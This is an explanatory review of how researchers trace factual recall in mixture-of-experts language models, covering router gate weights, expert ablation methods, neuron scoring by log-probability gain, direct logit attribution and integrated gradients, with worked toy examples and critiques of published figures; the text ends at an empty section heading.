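# Tracing Knowledge and Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models

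## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and what there is to explain

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a small network called the router, which selects a few experts for each token.

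Jacobs and colleagues introduced the mixture-of-experts idea in 1991, and Shazeer and colleagues used it to scale up large networks in 2017 (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, 2026). Its main appeal is that it saves computing resources. Qwen, the group behind several of the models studied here, claims in a model card that its Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B performs about as well as its own dense 7-billion-parameter model but took a quarter of the resources to train.

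This design helps researchers study how a model recalls a fact, because they can log exactly which experts ran on a given token. It also complicates their work, because changing anything early in the model can change which experts run later.

### One token through one layer

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "The capital of Canada is the city of". If the model recalls the fact, it gives "Ottawa" a high probability as the next token. The model makes this prediction at the last position in the prompt, so the token to trace is the final "of".

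The model first turns "of" into a vector, its embedding. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector to which every later part of the model adds its output. Call the residual stream at the entrance to layer $\ell$ $x^\ell$. The layer's attention heads combine information from this token and the earlier ones, which is how anything about "Canada" can reach the position of "of" at all. Their summed output $a^\ell$ goes into the stream:

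$$u^\ell = x^\ell + a^\ell$$

Before the experts see this vector, the layer normalises it, dividing by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned factor $\gamma^\ell$:

$$z^\ell = \frac{\gamma^\ell \odot u^\ell}{\mathrm{RMS}(u^\ell)}$$

The router holds one routing vector $r_n$ for each expert $n$. The router score of an expert is the dot product of its routing vector with the normalised input, so it is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions:

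$$s_n = r_n \cdot z^\ell$$

The router keeps the $k$ highest scorers and ignores the rest. Call the selected set $J$. Each selected expert $E_n$ processes the input, the layer multiplies its output by a gate weight $g_n$, and the weighted outputs go into the residual stream:

$$m^\ell = \sum_{n \in J} g_n E_n(z^\ell), \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x^\ell + a^\ell + m^\ell$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one number (a logit) per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

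Each step only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is the embedding plus every attention and expert output. Most methods for tracing facts rely on this. For example, a researcher can add a single expert's output to the stream and measure how much the log-probability of "Ottawa" rises (the log-probability gain), or split a router score into the parts that earlier layers contributed.

### Gate weights, before or after selection

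Suppose a small layer has six routed experts, A to F, and selects three for each token. For our token, the router scores are 1.61, 1.10, 0.69, 0.00, −0.11 and −0.51, whose exponentials are roughly 5, 3, 2, 1, 0.9 and 0.6, so the router selects A, B and C. What gate weights do they get?

Li, Zhang and colleagues apply the softmax after selection, over the selected experts only:

$$g_n = \frac{e^{s_n}}{\sum_{j \in J} e^{s_j}}$$

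The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In Li, Wang and colleagues' formula, the softmax comes before selection and covers all experts in the layer, so the denominator is 12.5 instead of 10, and A, B and C get 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The proportions are the same, but the weights add up to 0.8, so the routed part of the layer's output is a fifth smaller. Each paper gives one formula for all the models it covers, and both cover OLMoE and Mixtral, so at most one of the formulas can be right for each of those two models. It is safer to take the rule from the model's code when computing gate weights.

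Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, describe a mixed case, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which applies the softmax over all experts and then divides the selected weights by their sum. The softmax denominator cancels in this division, which leaves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again, so the paper's statement that the scores of unselected experts still influence the result seems to be a mistake. GLM-4.5-Air instead passes each score through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, before dividing by the sum over the selected experts. This would give the toy layer weights of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, a much flatter mixture from the same router scores.

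Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects. Li, Wang and colleagues write the shared expert as one more term in the layer's output, with its own weight $g_s$:

$$m^\ell = \sum_{n \in J} g_n E_n(z^\ell) + g_s E_s(z^\ell)$$

Designers hope that shared experts will learn material that all tokens need, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn a copy of it. Whether this happens has to be tested. A shared expert always runs, so knowing that it ran doesn't help with tracing, and only its output can differ from prompt to prompt.

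### Why researchers look for facts in feed-forward layers

Inside an expert are hundreds or thousands of neurons, depending on the model. In the form that Li, Zhang and colleagues give, the expert's output is a sum over them:

$$E(z) = \sum_i h_i(z)\, v_i, \qquad h_i(z) = \sigma(p_i \cdot z)\,(q_i \cdot z)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are learned vectors that the neuron compares with the input, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector. The activation $h_i$ sets how much of $v_i$ goes into the result. In 2020 Geva and colleagues proposed reading this as a memory in which the input-side vectors are keys, the output vectors are values, and an input that matches a key retrieves the corresponding value. In the simplest case, a neuron would have a key that matches contexts about Canada's capital and a value that raises the logit of "Ottawa", but real neurons rarely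 work this neatly.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tested the idea early on in BERT, a small dense model that fills in blanks. For a fact such as Ireland–capital–Dublin, they used a prompt with the answer left blank ("The capital of Ireland is ___"), raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its actual value, and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They repeated this with several wordings and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them, to filter out those that respond only to a particular phrasing. About four neurons per fact remained, out of almost 37,000 in the model. Two facts of the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts of different relations shared almost none.

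Setting the neurons' activations to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Neurons that the researchers had picked only for being highly active made almost no difference (a drop of 1.5% when suppressed). This is an impressive effect for four neurons, and a large part of why people expect to find facts in feed-forward layers. But around 70% of the probability remained, on average, when the neurons supposedly expressing the fact were set to zero. Dai and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept.

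In a mixture-of-experts model, how much a neuron's value contributes depends on its expert's gate weight as well as on how well its key matches the input. The same gate weight multiplies every neuron in the expert, and a neuron in an unselected expert contributes nothing, however well its key would have matched. So the parameters could contain an association that plays no part in the model's answer to a given prompt.

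### Storage, supply and routing

If removing an expert makes the answer worse, that doesn't necessarily mean the expert holds the fact. There are three separate questions here, and evidence about one is often little help in answering the others.

The storage question is which parameters hold the association between Canada and Ottawa, so that the model can produce it from many different prompts. The supply question is which component's output made "Ottawa" more likely at the end of this sentence in a single run. The routing question is what in the router's input, the residual stream, gave expert A a higher score than expert D.

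Different components can store an association, supply the answer and determine the routing, as in this made-up example. While processing the token "Canada", an expert in an early layer adds a vector related to Ottawa. Much later, an attention head copies this vector to the final "of", where an expert in layer 21 uses it to strongly increase the logit for "Ottawa". The layer-21 expert supplies most of the answer, though the association is arguably stored in the earlier one. The layer-21 expert's router score might come from a different component, such as one that responds to the words "the city of" and would have sent the token to the same expert in a sentence about Peru.

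The router's selection of an expert is poor evidence that the expert supplies the fact used in an answer. Contextual AI, which helped to develop OLMoE, reports training the model with a load-balancing loss, a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens over the experts. The router may therefore send a token to an expert partly because training discouraged leaving that expert idle. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) measured what individual experts contribute to factual answers and concluded that they could not have identified the experts that mattered from routing frequency alone.

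Researchers differ in how closely they limit their claims to what their experiments can show. Lu and colleagues state that their measurements do not identify where knowledge is stored. Bandarkar and colleagues say that the experts they find are important for retrieving a fact, but that they cannot tell whether these experts store it or perform another step in the retrieval. Li, Wang and colleagues go further and describe some experts as "repositories of domain-specific knowledge". Their evidence, log-probability gains and drops in performance after blocking experts, concerns what experts supply or what the model can do without, rather than storage.

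### Direct and total effects

An expert's output can raise the logit of "Ottawa" directly, or indirectly by changing what later layers compute. The direct effect of a component on a later quantity is how much that quantity changes when an experimenter alters the component's output and holds everything in between fixed. The total effect is how much it changes when the experimenter makes the same alteration and lets the rest of the model run.

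Suppose an expert in layer 10 adds 2.0 to the logit of "Ottawa". If we delete its output and hold the outputs of all later layers fixed, the logit falls by 2.0, which is the expert's direct effect. If we instead rerun the later layers after the deletion, the router in layer 14 might select a different expert that adds 1.5. The logit then falls by only 0.5, which is the first expert's total effect. An expert can also have a large total effect but no direct effect. For example, an expert in layer 3 may add nothing to the logit itself, but without its output the router in layer 20 doesn't select the expert that does.

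The later quantity can be the answer or an intermediate value, such as a router score in layer 20. Splitting a router score into contributions from earlier layers measures their direct effects on that score. The log-probability gain also measures a direct effect, because it skips the layers above. Removing an expert and generating the answer again measures the expert's total effect.

Dense models have the same two kinds of effect, but the gap between them is probably less predictable in a mixture-of-experts model because selection is all or nothing. If the third- and fourth-ranked experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the residual stream can swap one for the other.

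### Ways of taking an expert away

"We removed the expert" can describe at least three different operations. Take the toy layer again, with A, B and C selected at gate weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and D next in line. Suppose also that, at a gate weight of 1, the output of A would add 4 to the logit of "Ottawa", that of B would add 1, that of C nothing and that of D 3. (The numbers are invented, and they count direct effects only.)

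| Operation | A | B | C | D | Added to the logit of "Ottawa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 2.3 |
| Plain removal of A | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.3 |
| Removal with rescaling | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 |
| Removal with replacement | – | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.0 |

Plain removal deletes only A's weighted output. The resulting drop of 2.0 is exactly what A contributed (0.5 × 4), so this operation measures supply, meaning how much A's output added given the experts that ran. Lu and colleagues remove experts this way, with no replacement expert and no rescaling. This leaves the layer in an artificial state, because the remaining gate weights sum to 0.5 and later layers receive a smaller vector than this layer would normally produce.

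Removal with rescaling brings the total weight back to 1 by doubling the weights of B and C. This tests whether the other selected experts are enough without A, but the result mixes the effect of removing A with the effect of doubling B and C. If B had lowered the logit of "Ottawa" instead of raising it, doubling B's weight would have lowered the logit further, and the experimenter would have wrongly attributed that drop to the removal of A.

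With replacement, the next-ranked expert takes the removed expert's place. Bandarkar and colleagues do this by setting the target expert's router score to the lowest score in the layer, then letting the router select as usual. This measures how the model would perform if A were unavailable, which is useful for disabling a piece of knowledge or pruning a model, but it is a bad guide to how much A contributed. In the toy layer, D makes up for part of the loss. If D were as good as A on this prompt, A would look unimportant even though it had been supplying most of the answer. A clear drop under replacement is therefore strong evidence that A contributed, because the model did worse even with a substitute.

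In a model that applies the softmax over all experts and does not rescale, replacing A also raises B's weight from 0.24 to 0.37, because lowering A's score shrinks the denominator from 12.5 to 8.1.

Published results are hard to compare when it is unclear how experts were removed, as it sometimes is. Li, Wang and colleagues "block" up to ten experts but give no formula for the remaining weights. They comment that OLMoE's router picks alternative experts, which suggests that the blocked ones are replaced. The extent of the removal also varies. Lu and colleagues intervene only at the last position of the prompt, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues switch off up to 25 experts at once for a whole question and its answer.

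### Relation prompts, HIT@10 and MRR

Measuring any such loss requires questions with known answers. Li, Wang and colleagues use twelve relations from a dataset that Hernandez and colleagues published in 2024. Each prompt asks for one side of a relation. Some relations are ordinary facts, such as a country's capital or language. Others link an adjective to its opposite, a word to its first or last letter, a fruit to the colour of its inside, an object to the broader class it belongs to, or a job to its place of work. The rest link a name to a birthplace or religion, and an occupation to an age or gender. The age and gender prompts test stereotypes more than knowledge, so their answers are "correct" only in a weaker sense.

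Li, Wang and colleagues score the models with two measures, both of which depend on the rank of the correct answer among all the tokens the model could have predicted. HIT@10 is the share of questions on which the correct answer is among the ten top predictions. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, averages one divided by the rank:

$$\mathrm{HIT@10} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} \mathbb{I}(\mathrm{rank}_i \le 10), \qquad \mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i}$$

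$V$ is the set of questions, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gets four questions about capitals and ranks the correct answers 1, 2, 5 and 20. Three of the four are in the top ten, so HIT@10 is 0.75. MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 4, or about 0.44. If removing an expert moves "Ottawa" from rank 1 to rank 3 and leaves the other ranks unchanged, HIT@10 is still 0.75, but MRR falls to 0.27. MRR is more sensitive than HIT@10 to changes near the top of the list, but it barely responds to changes further down. A drop from rank 20 to rank 200 would lower it by about 0.01. Neither measure changes if the probability of "Ottawa" falls but its rank stays the same.

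Across the twelve relations, Qwen1.5-MoE averages a HIT@10 of 0.85 and an MRR of 0.63, but its performance varies widely between them. On the relation between occupations and ages, its MRR is 0.22, which Li, Wang and colleagues consider close to random, and blocking ten experts raises it to 0.36. They focus their analysis on relations where the models perform similarly. This seems right, because removing experts cannot show which of them supplied an answer the model didn't have.

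### The models

Nearly all the evidence comes from six open models. The parameter counts for OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE come from their developers, and those for the other four come from researchers who have worked with the models.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts per layer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
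| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 1, four times as wide | 14.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27, the first dense | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46, the first dense | 128 | 8 | 1 | 106 billion | 12 billion |

Papers give different figures for two entries. Li, Zhang and colleagues list 7 billion active parameters for Mixtral, while *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) lists 13 billion. The smaller figure can't be right, because each Mixtral expert is as wide as the entire feed-forward network of the dense Mistral-7B, both models have 32 layers, and Mixtral runs two experts in every layer.

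The other disagreement is over how many shared experts Qwen1.5-MoE has. Li, Wang and colleagues report one, while BestHub's *How Qwen1.5‑MoE‑A2.7B Matches 70B LLM Performance with Only 2.7B Activated Parameters* reports four. This looks like a difference in counting. The shared network has 5,632 neurons, exactly four times the 1,408 in a routed expert, and four networks that always run together with the same weight compute the same thing as one network four times as wide.

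The Qwen team says it "upcycled" Qwen1.5-MoE from a dense model, Qwen-1.8B, meaning that it started training from the dense model's weights rather than from random ones. Li, Wang and colleagues tentatively infer that Mixtral was upcycled from Mistral-7B. Experts that start as copies of one network may stay more alike than experts that start separately, in which case silencing one of them would harm performance less.

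The models also differ a great deal in how finely they divide computation among experts. A Mixtral layer has 28 possible pairs of experts, while a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. Removing one selected expert takes away, on average, half of the routed weight in Mixtral but an eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

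## Scoring neurons and experts by their effect on the correct answer

To score neurons, researchers run the model once per question, record what every neuron adds to the residual stream, and calculate how much each addition favours the correct answer. This is much faster than removing each of Qwen1.5-MoE's 1,440 routed experts in turn and rerunning every question. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) developed such a score, the log-probability gain, for dense models. Li, Wang and colleagues adapted it to mixture-of-experts models by including the gate weight. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the adapted score Gated-LPI and use it to follow models through training.

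### From a neuron's output to a list of experts

Take the prompt about Canada's capital again, and one neuron $i$ inside a selected expert $n$ in layer $\ell$. At the final "of", this neuron adds the vector $g_n h_i v_i$ to the residual stream, which is its output vector multiplied by its activation and by its expert's gate weight. The neuron's score is the log-probability of "Ottawa" with this vector added to the stream, minus the log-probability without it:

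$$G = \log p(w \mid u^\ell + g_n h_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid u^\ell)$$

Here $w$ is the correct answer and $u^\ell$ is the stream just before the experts of layer $\ell$ add to it. The probabilities are the ones the model would give if it stopped at this point and multiplied the vector by the output matrix straight away. Replacing the neuron's vector with the expert's whole weighted output, $g_n E_n(z^\ell)$, gives a score for the expert. (Li, Wang and colleagues call theirs a neuron score but define the vector as the expert's output, so it isn't always clear which they mean.)

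To get from scores to experts, they work through one relation at a time:

1. Run a prompt and save, for each layer, the residual stream at the last position, the gate weights and the neurons' activations.
2. Calculate the score of every neuron that ran, including those in shared experts. Neurons in unselected experts score zero.
3. Do the same for the other prompts of the relation (other countries and their capitals) and keep the 100 neurons with the highest scores.
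4. Count how many of the 100 belong to each expert, and list the five routed experts with the most.

Li, Wang and colleagues do not specify how they combine scores from different prompts in the third step. This matters in a mixture-of-experts model because a neuron runs only when the router selects its expert. Suppose a neuron scores 1.0 on four prompts out of ten, and the router doesn't select its expert on the other six. Its average is 0.4 over all ten prompts but 1.0 over the four on which it ran. Averaging over all prompts favours experts that the router selects often, while averaging over only the prompts on which the neuron ran favours experts that are useful on a few prompts.

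Both papers also leave the final normalisation out of their formulas. This step rescales the whole stream, so adding a long vector shrinks everything already there. That could raise or lower a neuron's score even if the neuron has nothing to do with Ottawa. Anyone comparing results should check whether the code includes this step.

### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Ottawa" and "Toronto", and their logits are equal before the layer's experts run, so each has a probability of 0.5. A neuron then adds 2 to the logit of "Ottawa" and leaves the logit of "Toronto" unchanged. This raises the probability of "Ottawa" to 0.881, so the neuron's score is $\log(0.881/0.5)$, or 0.566.

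If the neuron's expert has a gate weight of 0.25, the neuron adds only 0.5 to the logit. The probability rises to 0.622 and the score is 0.219. This is 39% of the score at full weight, rather than 25%, because each further increase in the logit raises the log-probability by less. Scoring the neuron first and then multiplying by the gate weight would incorrectly give 0.142.

When two such neurons run at full weight, they raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.982. This is a gain of 0.675 in log probability, well below the 1.132 you get by adding their individual scores of 0.566. No number of neurons could gain more than 0.693 here, because the probability cannot exceed 1.

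The score also depends heavily on how probable the correct answer already is. If "Ottawa" starts with a lead of 4, the neuron raises its probability from 0.982 to 0.998 and scores 0.016. If "Ottawa" starts 4 behind, the same neuron output scores 1.891, over a hundred times as much.

A general formula shows why. Let $b_j$ be the amount that a neuron adds to the logit of token $j$, and $\pi_j$ the probability of that token beforehand. Then, ignoring normalisation,

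$$G = b_w - \log \sum_j \pi_j e^{b_j}$$

When the correct answer is very unlikely and the neuron doesn't affect other tokens, the sum is close to 1 and the score is close to $b_w$. In this case, scores roughly add up. When the answer is almost certain, the sum is close to $e^{b_w}$, so the two terms cancel and the score is close to zero.

Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score that was at least approximately additive, and checked how close this one comes. For each sentence, they divided the straight line from Llama-7B's initial embedding to its final residual stream into 60 steps and calculated the log-probability of the correct answer at each step. On average, the log-probability rose almost linearly for the first 40 steps and then flattened. They recognise that the score may therefore give the deepest layers too little credit. Scoring neurons by the rise in probability instead has the opposite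 bias and picks neurons almost entirely from layers 23 to 31.

The scores also fail to add up in their results. For questions about capitals, the scores of Llama-7B's feed-forward layers sum to 4.30, while the scores of the individual neurons in those layers sum to 5.1. For questions about languages, the sums are 1.74 and 2.5.

A bigger problem with adding up neuron scores is that the positive and negative scores mostly cancel. On capitals, the positive scores sum to 77.6, so negative scores must cancel about 72 of that. The 100 highest-scoring neurons sum to 6.3, more than the total for all neurons. Thousands of other neurons also push the probability up or down by small amounts that nearly cancel, so this doesn't mean that 100 neurons supply the whole answer.

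One way to divide a joint effect fairly is to average each component's contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added. In the example, each of the two neurons adds 0.566 if it comes first and 0.109 if it comes second, so each gets 0.3375, and the two shares add up to the joint effect of 0.675. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies a method of this kind to all 256 experts in Mixtral, on tasks that include naming the capitals of 20 countries. The method takes a lot of compute because the model has to run with many different combinations of components switched off.

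### Direct logit attribution

A simpler score skips the softmax and records only what a component adds to the logit of the correct answer:

$$D = o_w \cdot (g_n h_i v_i)$$

where $o_w$ is the row of the output matrix for token $w$. This is direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses it to split the answer's logit into contributions from each attention and feed-forward step, again ignoring normalisation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies it to whole experts and describes the contributions as approximately additive. They become exactly additive if the researcher fixes the divisor in the final normalisation at its value from the original run.

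In the two-token example, direct logit attribution gives the neuron a score of 2 whether "Ottawa" starts level with the other token, ahead of it or behind it, and gives two such neurons a combined score of 4. This makes it the better choice for comparing components in different layers, or for calculating what fraction of a logit came from one expert.

Direct logit attribution ignores the other tokens' logits, even though a token's probability depends on them. A neuron that adds 2 to every token's logit also scores 2, though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Yu and Ananiadou give an example with four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 produces the same probabilities as adding 6, 4, 4 and 4. Direct logit attribution gives the first token a score of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, while the log-probability gain is 1.81 in both. A researcher can avoid this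 problem by subtracting what the component adds to the logit of a rival answer such as "Toronto", but then the result depends on the choice of rival.

### Integrated gradients

Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the four or so neurons per fact in BERT. If $\bar h_i$ is a neuron's activation in the original run and $P(h)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is set to $h$, the score is

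$$A_i = \bar h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar h_i)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha$$

They approximated the integral with 20 values of $\alpha$. For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar h_i) - P(0)$, the probability lost by setting the neuron to zero and rerunning the rest of the model. So integrated gradients measures a total effect, unlike the log-probability gain and direct logit attribution.

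This identity holds only if the experimenter changes one neuron at a time. Dai and colleagues report that processing a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. Scaling each of BERT's nearly 37,000 neurons separately would take more than six million runs of the model, too many for that time, so they presumably scaled many neurons together. In that case the scores add up to the effect of silencing the whole group, and an individual neuron's score needn't match the effect of silencing it alone.

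In a mixture-of-experts model, integrated gradients also misses the part of a neuron's total effect that comes from changing which experts run. As the neuron's activation rises, a later router might replace one expert with another, making the probability of the answer jump. The gradient measures the slope on either side of the jump but not the jump itself. Researchers studying these models often want to know about this omitted effect.

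Here are the three scores for the two-token example, assuming that nothing later in the model reacts:

| Situation | Direct logit attribution | Log-probability gain | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, one neuron | 2 | 0.566 | 0.381 |
| Even odds, one neuron at gate weight 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.122 |
| Even odds, two neurons together | 4 | 0.675 | 0.482 |
| "Ottawa" 4 ahead, one neuron | 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
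| "Ottawa" 4 behind, one neuron | 2 | 1.891 | 0.101 |

None of these scores shows whether a neuron has anything to do with a fact, because some neurons will score highest whatever the prompts are about. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) uses the same integrated-gradients procedure to look for neurons behind grammatical phenomena.

### Do high-scoring neurons matter?

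Yu and Ananiadou tested their score on two dense models, GPT2-large and Llama-7B. They used questions whose answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month, and kept those on which the model ranked the correct answer among its top ten predictions and above other answers of the same type. For each question, they chose ten feed-forward neurons by each of eight methods, set their parameters to zero and ran the model again. The average probability of the correct answer was as follows for the original models and four of the methods:

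| How they chose the ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing silenced | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Log-probability gain | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Rise in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Silencing ten neurons out of about 350,000 cut the probability of the correct answer by more than half in Llama-7B, so the score finds neurons that matter. It does only slightly better than the method in the third row of the table, which Yu and Ananiadou describe as similar to direct logit attribution. Silencing the most active neurons (last row) did no harm at all, so activation alone is a poor guide to which neurons matter. Yu and Ananiadou leave a comparison with integrated gradients to future work.

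Silencing a larger set, the top 200 attention neurons and top 100 feed-forward neurons for each question, lowered Llama-7B's probability of the correct answer by 99.6%, compared with 0.14% for the same number of random neurons.

A high score is good evidence that a neuron matters, but neurons with low scores can matter too. Yu and Ananiadou distinguish "value neurons", which raise the probability of the answer directly, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. They find query neurons by taking the dot product of an earlier neuron's output with a value neuron's input vector. Silencing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers cut Llama-7B's probability of the correct answer by 95%, even though many of these neurons did not have high scores themselves. The log-probability gain would also miss neurons that affect the answer only through later routing.

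Li, Wang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison of methods for the gated score. They block whole experts instead.

### Which experts hold the top neurons

For five of the relations, these are the five routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE with the most top-100 neurons. The first number is the layer and the second is the expert.

| Relation | Top five routed experts |
|---|---|
| Country and capital | 20/59, 21/48, 22/1, 21/14, 18/38 |
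| Country and language | 22/16, 20/59, 23/20, 21/20, 19/3 |
| Name and birthplace | 20/59, 23/20, 19/42, 22/37, 16/13 |
| Word and first letter | 19/7, 16/41, 16/49, 18/41, 19/45 |
| Word and last letter | 19/7, 16/41, 16/49, 19/45, 18/41 |

Expert 59 in layer 20 appears in all three geographical lists and in neither of the lists about letters, which is some evidence of specialisation. The last two rows contain the same five experts, although the model's MRR is 0.96 on first letters and only 0.27 on last letters. This is likely because these experts raise the probability of single letters in general, and a neuron that does so will score well whichever letter is correct.

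The same could be true of capitals. Yu and Ananiadou found that one of the top neurons in GPT2-large favours the tokens for Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland, Belarus and several other countries. Such a neuron would help with any question whose answer is a country, even if it stored no facts about particular countries. To find neurons that favour "Ottawa" in particular, a researcher would have to compare the gain for "Ottawa" with the gain for other capitals.

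Counting an expert's high-scoring neurons also loses information. Suppose one expert has ten neurons that each add 0.3 to the logit of "Ottawa" and ten that each subtract 0.3, while another has a single neuron that adds 2. The first expert has more high-scoring neurons, but its net effect is zero. This probably happens in practice, given how much the positive and negative scores cancel in Llama-7B. Scoring the expert's whole output avoids the problem and takes less computation.

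Wide experts also have an advantage. In Qwen1.5-MoE, about 75 of the top 100 neurons are in shared experts. On each prompt, the shared expert runs 5,632 neurons per layer, and the four selected routed experts together run the same number, so you'd expect about 50 by chance. But the gate weights of the four routed experts average at most 0.25, which lowers the scores of all their neurons. If the shared expert has a larger weight, that alone could explain much of the difference.

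When Li, Wang and colleagues extend the list to the top 300 neurons, the routed share rises from 25% to 38%. They interpret this as the router bringing in additional experts for complex tasks, but they changed only the length of the list, not the tasks. A longer list includes more ordinary neurons, so the routed share should move towards the routed experts' share of all the neurons that ran.

The numbering of the shared neurons is also odd. Li, Wang and colleagues list the numbers of the top five neurons for each of five relations. The shared expert has 5,632 neurons, yet none of the 25 numbers is above 1,270. If the top neurons were spread evenly, the chance of all 25 numbers being below 1,408 (the width of a routed expert) would be about one in $10^{15}$. Perhaps the numbering restarts every 1,408 neurons because the shared expert is equivalent to four experts of normal width, or the analysis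 covered only a quarter of the shared expert, or these neurons belong to routed experts. Until someone checks the code, the 75% figure is hard to rely on.

The expert lists have similar problems. The text describes them as counts of top-100 neurons, but the caption of the full table calls them the "most frequently selected experts", which would measure routing instead. The text is more specific and is probably right. The Qwen1.5-MoE list for an object's broader class also includes expert 25 in layer 21 twice.

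### Six models compared

Li, Wang and colleagues also score whole layers and compare three mixture-of-experts models with three dense ones. They define layer efficiency as the total gain of all the feed-forward (or expert) layers divided by the number of layers. The figures below are from their June 2025 preprint, except for the combined gain (the sum of the two columns before it) and the peak depth (the peak layer divided by the number of layers).

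| Model | Layers | Feed-forward gain | Attention gain | Combined gain | Peak layer | Peak depth | Layer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 32 | 5.16 | 4.03 | 9.19 | 24.82 | 77.6% | 0.161 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 6.49 | 4.14 | 10.63 | 27.08 | 84.6% | 0.203 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.74 | 2.96 | 9.70 | 26.64 | 83.2% | 0.211 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 7.36 | 3.18 | 10.54 | 20.36 | 84.8% | 0.307 |
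| OLMoE | 16 | 4.98 | 4.40 | 9.38 | 13.53 | 84.6% | 0.311 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 6.79 | 3.03 | 9.82 | 26.66 | 83.3% | 0.212 |

They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient per layer, but they report different sizes for the advantage. The published abstract in the ACL Anthology gives 31%. The preprint's abstract gives 37%, which its introduction derives from efficiencies of 0.294 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.213 for Qwen1.5-7B. Its table gives 0.307 and 0.203, an advantage of 51%. The preprint's text and table seem to use results from different runs, and neither pair of numbers produces 31%.

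Whichever figure is right, most of Qwen1.5-MoE's advantage comes from having fewer layers. In the table, its total feed-forward gain is only 13% higher than Qwen1.5-7B's. Dividing by 24 layers instead of 32 adds another 33%, for a combined advantage of 51%. With the efficiencies from the introduction, the total gain is only about 3% higher, so almost all of the difference comes from the layer count. OLMoE has the highest efficiency of the six models and the lowest total feed-forward gain because it has only 16 layers.

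Mixtral and Mistral are a much better comparison because they have the same number of layers. Their efficiencies are nearly identical, at 0.212 and 0.211, which suggests that mixture-of-experts layers are not inherently more efficient in this sense.

It's also doubtful that gain per layer measures efficiency, since layers differ in how much computation they use. Dividing by active parameters would make Qwen1.5-MoE (2.7 billion) look almost three times as efficient as Qwen1.5-7B, but Mixtral (13 billion) only about half as efficient as Mistral. A higher gain also doesn't mean better answers. Llama-7B has a lower feed-forward gain than Qwen1.5-7B (5.16 against 6.49) but a higher MRR (0.70 against 0.62).

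The totals of the layer scores are also less informative than they look. Each attention or feed-forward layer is scored from the point that the previous one reached, so the scores add up exactly to the correct answer's final log-probability minus its log-probability at the initial embedding. If the reported totals are sums of these scores, as the formulas suggest, a model can have a higher combined gain only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability at the end or a lower one at the start. The combined gains of the two Qwen models are nearly the same (10.54 and 10.63), but the mixture-of-experts model gets a little more of its gain from feed-forward layers and a little less from attention.

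### "Mid-activation, late-amplification"

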